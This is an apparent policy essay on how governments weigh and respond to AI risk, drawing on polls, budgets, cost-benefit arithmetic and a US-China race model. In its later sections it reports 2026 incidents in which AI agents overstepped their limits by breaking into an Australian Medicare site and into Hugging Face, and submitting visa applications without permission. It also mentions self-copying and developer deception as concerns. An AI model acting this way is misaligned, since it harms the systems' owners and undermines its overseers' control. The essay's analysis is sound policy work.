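Governments can act on a risk without spending much on it. They usually respond to a dangerous product with regulation, which costs the treasury little and the manufacturer a lot. Nuclear power has no human adversary, yet governments regulate it more strictly than almost any other industry. A comparison of budgets alone would leave out this kind of response.

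### A culprit the state wants to succeed

If an American company's AI system caused a disaster, the US government would have to act against a firm it relied on, whereas it had no stake in al-Qaeda's success. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that AI had become an engine of American economic growth. The armed forces also used the industry's products, reportedly including technology from the AI company Anthropic in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

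The AI industry also opposes strict regulation. Birnbaum reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those who had put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation. The makers of airport scanners lobbied for more precaution, whereas most political spending on AI is meant to reduce it.

When a harm can be traced to a national champion, that company's government may respond more slowly than others but still respond. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, although the cause lay with the American manufacturer. The American regulator followed within days.

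It is also hard to say which officials to blame for failing to stop the harm. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28 percent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Officials who expect voters to spread the blame this widely risk little by doing nothing.

### What people thought in 2017

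Friedman's list of 100 risks included artificial intelligence. The table shows its rank, with the score in brackets, alongside those of three risks it might resemble.

| Rank out of 100 (score) | Artificial intelligence | Cyberattacks | Nuclear war | Nuclear meltdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending priority | 88th (0.26) | 17th (0.67) | 21st (0.66) | 49th (0.53) |
| Unfairness to victims | 93rd (0.26) | 34th (0.55) | 11th (0.70) | 29th (0.58) |
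| Government responsibility | 69th (0.39) | 4th (0.83) | 1st (0.86) | 9th (0.78) |
| Harm in a disastrous year | 97th (0.25) | 28th (0.62) | 5th (0.72) | 40th (0.58) |
| Likely to get worse | 75th (0.38) | 3rd (0.81) | 31st (0.61) | 64th (0.43) |
| Worry | 90th (0.30) | 19th (0.61) | 7th (0.73) | 29th (0.56) |

Respondents ranked AI below benign tumours, and above only nanotechnology, hernias and extraterrestrials, for the harm it might do in a disastrous year. They answered five years before ChatGPT was released, and many probably pictured a household robot or a chess program.

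AI's low rank overstates respondents' indifference to its risks, because the list also included some of the harms AI might cause. A hostile group that used AI to start an epidemic would be committing biological terrorism, which ranked 14th for spending. Respondents cared a good deal about misuse and war when the list named the attack without mentioning AI. However, no other item on the list covered loss of control.

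Friedman's three-score formula gives AI 0.25, close to its actual score of 0.26. Under the formula, AI could rise in the ranking without killing anybody. If people came to see it as being as unfair to its victims as nuclear war, and as much the government's job to prevent, it would score 0.64 and rank about 24th. If they came to see it as they saw a meltdown on both counts, it would score 0.55 and rank about 45th.

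### What people fear in 2026

Concern has grown since then. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), cites an earlier survey in which 34 percent of Americans thought high-level AI might be harmful and 12 percent feared catastrophic outcomes. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 percent said the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure the increase, since a person can call a risk high without expecting the outcome.

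Extinction was still the least common fear reported from that poll. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Birnbaum's article on a Quinnipiac poll from March also focuses on harms other than extinction. In that poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and 55 percent said it would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier.

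People do worry about loss of control when pollsters ask. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use the models to harm others. Public concern, like government spending, therefore seems to lean somewhat toward human adversaries. Respondents who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, which suggests that some of the fear of catastrophe is general dislike of the technology.

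About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict AI's 69th place for government responsibility, because AP-NORC let people call every goal important, while Friedman made them choose. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to give protecting workers the same rating.

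Surveys of more selected groups are less useful here. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) gave members of the public scenarios of AI in use and found that they named a wide range of dangers, although earlier work had suggested that most people knew of only a few. This finding is more relevant to ordinary failures than to mass death.

The parties haven't split over AI as they did over COVID-19. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans called extinction a high risk, a narrower gap.

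### When voters have to choose

AI ranks low when people have to choose among their worries. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda et al. 2026) reports a July 2026 survey that asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The economy came first with 29 percent, and fewer than 4 percent named AI. By comparison, nearly half of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem in October 2001, and nearly half named COVID-19 in April 2020. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of that size.

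Later polls mostly show the same pattern. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. In the November exit polls, voters choosing their most important issue from a list most often picked the economy, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026). But in a September Emerson poll, AI regulation came immediately after immigration and petrol prices among the factors assessed, according to UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors*. So AI can rank fairly high on a list that includes it, though few people raise it unprompted.

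Where AI did affect votes, the issue was often data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed one in their community. Respondents to the Quinnipiac poll gave electricity costs, water use and noise as their main reasons. A politician could satisfy those voters by moving the data centre to another county, which would not reduce the risk of AI catastrophe.

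Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in the spring of 2026, 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, against 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living. Since officials act on the blame they expect, these expectations may affect policy more than the views of the 80 percent who want AI under human control.

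### One percent of everybody

Some people who want strong precautions against AI argue that even a small chance of human extinction is intolerable. This sounds like Cheney's doctrine, but it doesn't require treating a small chance as a certainty, as his literal version does. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, or about 0.1 percent a year. With 340 million Americans, the expected loss is 340,000 American deaths a year, 34 times the figure for a pandemic like COVID-19. At Stern and Wiener's $6.5 million a life, that is $2.2 trillion a year. A measure that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth $22 billion a year, more than the whole federal budget for health security.

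The result depends almost entirely on the 1 percent probability. If the chance over ten years is one in a million, the expected annual loss falls to 34 American deaths and about $220 million. Glennerster and colleagues could estimate the probability of a pandemic from 476 past epidemics, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, raised this difficulty when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked him about a principle calling for precautions. He endorsed the principle but was uneasy about its "implicit premise that AI systems have a significant probability of posing an existential risk". He expected AI to become superhuman at specific tasks long before it became superhuman in general. Someone who agrees with him might still want precautions, but would aim them at narrower dangers.

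Surveys don't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. But the definition of catastrophic included damage of more than $100 billion, so the September 2001 attacks, at about $200 billion, would have qualified. The figure is alarming, but it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

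A single event can substantially change lay people's estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 percent, and it rose most among people who had known least about the subject. The attendees may have learned something, and they don't represent the public because they chose to attend. Even so, estimates that change this easily are a poor basis for a budget.

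One reply is that the case for worrying about AI never rested on surveys. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled his colleagues and argued that the results refuted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* answered that the book had been influential because it explained why such systems could be dangerous. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, likens doubts about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism. That comparison is unfair, because people who deny climate change reject measurements, while people who doubt that AI will cause extinction reject an argument about something that hasn't happened.

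Bostrom has also counted future generations. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10 million billion lives would depend on humanity's survival, and reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument has the same problem as Cheney's literal rule. When the loss is this large, almost any probability justifies almost any precaution, and a government can no longer tell a serious danger from a fanciful one. The argument would justify unlimited spending to guard against high-energy physics experiments and extraterrestrials, both of which were on Friedman's list. Physicists could answer the fear about their experiments by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years. There is no such reassurance about AI,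 and that is a better reason to take it seriously than the size of the stakes.

### Precaution that helps a rival

Airport checks cost money and take time, and stockpiled masks cost money, but neither made the country weaker than its rivals. Pandemic preparation lets other states free-ride, but a state that slows AI development alone may lose income and military strength to rivals that don't slow down.

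An invented example shows how this affects the incentives. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost each of two rival countries $100 trillion. The yearly chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if both race, 1.5 percent if one slows down, and 0.5 percent if both do. A country that races alone gains $0.8 trillion from its lead, and the other loses the same amount. The table shows one country's expected loss for the year, in trillions of dollars.

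| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Country races | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Country slows down | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The country does best to slow down if it trusts its rival to do the same, and to race if it doesn't. An agreement with good inspections could therefore hold. But the country would race whatever its rival did if the lead were worth more than $1 trillion, or if its leaders thought the danger was a tenth as large. Agreeing on the size of the risk may be as important as trust.

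Voters' answers depend on how pollsters put this choice to them. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach over developing AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half said competing with China was highly important. But most people in the CBS survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop its development altogether. Many Americans evidently want both to go slowly and to stay ahead, so politicians can cite public support for either position.

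Some precautions give up little or no advantage over rivals. Preventing the theft of a powerful model protects a state's lead as well as the public, and so does checking that a military system obeys orders. These precautions are comparable to locking up nuclear material. The choice is harder when a measure would delay or forbid something a rival might build. The maximin rule gives no clear answer in those cases, because people on each side can point to a different worst case.

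### Learning from the first disaster

Every lasting reform in the earlier cases came after people had died. Regulators also made flying safe largely by investigating crashes. Learning this way means that people die first, but it works when the survivors can try again.

Extinction or a permanent loss of human control would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. The past is also a worse guide than usual to such risks, because people can only look back on a history without human extinction, however high the danger has been. A government that waits for a salient example will act too late in the cases where the expected loss is greatest.

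Not every AI catastrophe is of this kind. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would leave the rest of the world able to respond, and smaller accidents might come first as warnings. Warnings can also mislead, as SARS misled some American policymakers. If engineers shut down a misbehaving AI system within hours, officials could conclude that the danger is real, or that engineers will always be able to shut such systems down in time.

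## How governments have reacted to AI danger

In the summer of 2026, governments had several warnings in which AI agents acted without permission but nobody died. In June, an OpenAI agent that was gathering Australian health data during training got into a government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In July, several hundred of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

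OpenAI didn't notice the Australian breach until August and told the government in September by writing to a public email address, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's version of the story. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes officials' emails and texts that show how much the delay worried them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

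Several governments therefore faced nearly the same problem at about the same time, and the company responsible was known. Their responses help show which of the three explanations applies to AI.

### Public money for AI safety

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The United States spent that much on homeland security every 75 minutes in 2017. The Strategic National Stockpile, part of the neglected pandemic budget, gets a hundred times as much as the center.

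The centre has also struggled to keep a director. It hired one in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and a replacement resigned after a few months, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* from HeadTopics, which is also an aggregator. The article adds that the centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments.

Congress may increase the centre's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill Republicans hoped to pass before Democrats take over the House in January would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate any money it authorises.

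Britain's AI Security Institute received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year, which Mint calls the largest budget of any agency that tests advanced models. That annual budget is about a thirtieth of Britain's counterterrorism budget. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but safety is only part of its work. It enforces the EU's AI law on the makers of general-purpose models and also promotes European AI.

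Public budgets understate the total effort to reduce AI danger, because AI companies pay to test their own models. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to prepare for a pandemic. But the companies also decide when a model is safe enough to release, and a government without its own testers can't easily check their judgement.

The British government announced more money in its October 2026 Budget. The table's figures, from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), are totals and may cover several years.

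| New spending | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| Cyber defences | 154 |
| Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies | 140 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| National Agentic Security Unit, for incidents involving rogue AI agents | 40 |

Excluding the investment in British companies, the total is £479 million. Two-thirds of that is for biological and cyber threats, and 8 percent is for the one unit that deals only with AI agents acting without permission. The AI Security Institute can also work on that problem, so its true share of the funding is higher than 8 percent.

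The funding for biological threats may also help against ordinary disease. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A system that can detect an engineered virus should also detect a natural one, just as American spending on anthrax defence paid for public health laboratories. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised another £200 million in credits for their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. That is more than the government is putting into the initiative, and it makes the laboratory partly dependent on companies whose products it may have to warn about.

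### What government testers look for

Britain and the United States changed the names and priorities of their AI testing bodies in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. In June the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name. It told the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems. In September the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

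Britain's AI Security Institute still works on loss of control. It has tested whether models could copy themselves without permission, and in 2025 it started a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. But the work featured on its website is mainly about misuse. One study found that the best openly available models match the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, so hostile users now wait less time for a capable model that no company can switch off.

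Proposals in Congress also focus on hostile actors. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would test for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Another bill, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would produce voluntary standards for protecting American models from foreign exploitation. One of its sponsors, George Whitesides, argued that every month the US keeps China from stealing American progress is another month to build safeguards.

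Tests for dangerous skills are useful whether a person or the model itself misuses them. A model that can't break into a power company's network for a terrorist can't do so on its own initiative either. But the tests don't show whether a capable model would try, which is the question the summer's incidents raised.

Testers may also concentrate on misuse because it is easier to measure. They can ask a model to carry out a step in a cyberattack and see whether it succeeds, but an agent may exceed its instructions only in circumstances that nobody thought to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom HeadTopics quotes, says that older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missed errors it made along the way.

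Laws cover loss of control over AI better than budgets do. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, published in 2025, lists four dangers for companies to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules on these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

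California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. But a company has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived its developer outside a test in a way that points to greater catastrophic risk. The law might not have required a report of the Australian breach.

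This division matches the way governments treated enemies and faulty products in earlier cases.

### The American response

Before the summer, President Trump had preferred a voluntary approach. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a scheme in which companies could let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from the same month that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By September, Congress had not passed any safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until it did.

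On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

In early October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, named with the administration's new term for AI, and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's job is to plan responses to "SI-enabled threats" (Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*). After the first meeting, he stressed espionage and competition from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).

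The task force is concerned with more than enemies. It commissioned a study of cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it is also considering whether companies should have to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Clayton told an interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the initiative had no lasting strategy and no authority from Congress.

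Pressure on Congress grew after the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This is hard to reconcile with the polls in which few people named AI as their main concern, although voters can care about an issue without putting it first. More than two dozen House members formed a caucus to investigate AI failures quickly and tell Congress what caused them. Trahan was rewriting a bill she had drafted with a Republican so that it would widen incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

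Fear of China moved Congress faster than the rogue agents had. A spying scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, broke at the end of October. Within a month the Commerce Department had closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. But Lau and colleagues also report that by May the same department had approved sales that an American company wanted, of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

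### The Australian response

Australia's parliament set up an inquiry into AI in August, before the public knew about the Medicare breach. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared at a hearing in October, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Kwon repeated the company's apology and supported compulsory reporting of such incidents. The committee then advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that the committee called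 for monitoring the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans a safety regulator with power to penalise companies that refuse independent checks or are slow to report incidents. The government will also consider a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

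These are still plans. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, an anonymous blog that follows AI incidents. The government has not published the review's findings, and expected to pass its legislation in early 2027.

According to HeadTopics, Australia expects to give AI companies that report breaches promptly some protection from penalties. This addresses a problem that governments know from epidemics, where countries that report an outbreak can suffer for it, as South Africa did over Omicron. An AI company that reports a breach likewise risks fines and bad publicity that it might avoid by keeping quiet.

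### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By November the two governments still had not said publicly what would count as an incident, and an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would.

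Such a channel could matter a great deal after an accident. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power network the way OpenAI's agents got into the Australian website, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the United States had attacked them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both armed forces complied, an officer like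 Stanislav Petrov would still have the chance to recognise a false alarm. The new commitment seems broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither commitment includes inspections or slows the development of more powerful systems. Three days before the meeting, the United States issued its new rule on access to chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw such curbs as a threat to the improvement in relations. The two countries have agreed on the easiest kind of cooperation, in which neither gives up any advantage.

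### Which explanation fits

If fear drove the response, governments should have done the most just after the incidents became public and in places where people felt threatened. Australia and Britain fit this fairly well. Australia announced its regulator about two months after it learned of the breach. The Straits Times linked Britain's new funding to the summer's incidents and to fear of cyberattacks. Two days before Britain announced the funding, governments around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, but the British government must have planned most of the spending earlier. The American testing centre got no new money, although American companies had built the agents. It's too early to know whether interest will fade, as it did in Canada after SARS.

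Britain's Budget and the American bills concentrate on hostile users, which fits the moral explanation. But they would look much the same if officials were simply funding what they know how to test.

The incentive explanation predicts that governments will choose cheap, visible measures, give work to existing agencies, and go easy on companies they want to succeed. It fits the United States best. A voluntary accord and a 120-day study cost almost nothing, and they let the president show he has acted without obstructing an industry he wants to lead the world.

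The comparison with Australia strengthens this reading. The same company's agents caused the trouble in both countries, but Australia has no leading AI developer of its own, so any penalties would fall mainly on foreign firms. Its government had another reason to be angry, because it was a victim of the breach and learned about it three months late. However, it doesn't want to drive the industry away, because ministers hope that AI companies will build data centres there. Two countries are too few to settle the question, but the next Congress will provide another test. If the incentive explanation is right and American politicians now believe that AI decides votes, they should become stricter even if nothing worse happens.

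### Restraint or neglect

The response can be defended as proportionate because the harm has been small. No one died in any of the incidents, and Australia's defence minister said the review had found the country's cybersecurity protections really good. OpenAI says it has added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. Governments also know little about which rules would work, and a law written for the agents of 2026 could be obsolete within two years. If they acted as though the first AI disaster had already happened, they could waste a lot of money, as the United States did after 2001.

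The opposite view is that governments are neglecting AI as they neglected pandemics after SARS and avian influenza killed few of their citizens. Deaths so far are a poor guide to a heavy-tailed risk. The Australian breach went unnoticed for about two months, so there may be others that nobody has found.

Whether a testing centre is worth its budget depends heavily on the probability of disaster. At $6.5 million a life, a disaster that killed a million Americans would cost $6.5 trillion. A centre with $100 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a disaster by one in 65,000. That is only about 1.5 percent of the risk for someone who puts the yearly chance at one in a thousand. But someone who puts it at one in a million would find even the present $10 million too much, because removing the whole risk would be worth only $6.5 million a year.

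Neither side can prove its estimate of the chance of disaster, and testing might not reduce that chance. But an incident-reporting system would cost little and would show how often AI agents escape their limits, so it makes sense even to people who think disaster is very unlikely. The case against regulating is much stronger for measures that would delay useful systems or let a rival take the lead.

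### After a deadly attack

If an extremist group used AI to sabotage a city's water supply and killed 300 people, the victims would be on the news every day, the government would have an enemy to pursue, and officials would be asked why they had not prevented it, as happened after the September 11 attacks. The American government would probably turn to the agencies that already lead its response to AI, including the intelligence services, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

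Some of what governments did after a deadly AI attack would help. Police and intelligence agencies are the right people to find a group that is planning another one, and the attack might finally bring government testers enough money. But officials might also want measures that voters could see, such as identity checks for everyone who uses a chatbot or a ban on foreign models. Members of the House have already introduced a bill to bar Chinese-developed open models from government devices. Such bans could reduce spying, but they would not stop an American company's agent from exceeding its instructions. Governments could neglect research on controlling such agents because, like the work of informers, it is invisible to voters.

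The government might also go after the wrong culprit, as it arguably did in Iraq. A deadly failure by an AI agent could look like sabotage by China, and leaders who treated a small chance of sabotage as a certainty might retaliate before engineers found the cause. The channel between Washington and Beijing is a safeguard against this if officials have agreed by then how to use it.

A deadly accident that clearly involved no enemy would probably lead to regulation closer to that of aviation or nuclear power. Governments might still overreact, as they arguably did to the Three Mile Island accident, but the rules would at least apply to the company that had failed.

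In either case, much would depend on which plans were ready, as the Hart-Rudman proposal was in 2001. In late 2026, Congress had proposals for NSA reviews and tighter chip controls, mostly aimed at hostile users and rivals. It also had Trahan's proposal for audits and a business group's plan, reported by Lau and colleagues, to require incident reporting and let the government stop the release of catastrophically risky models.
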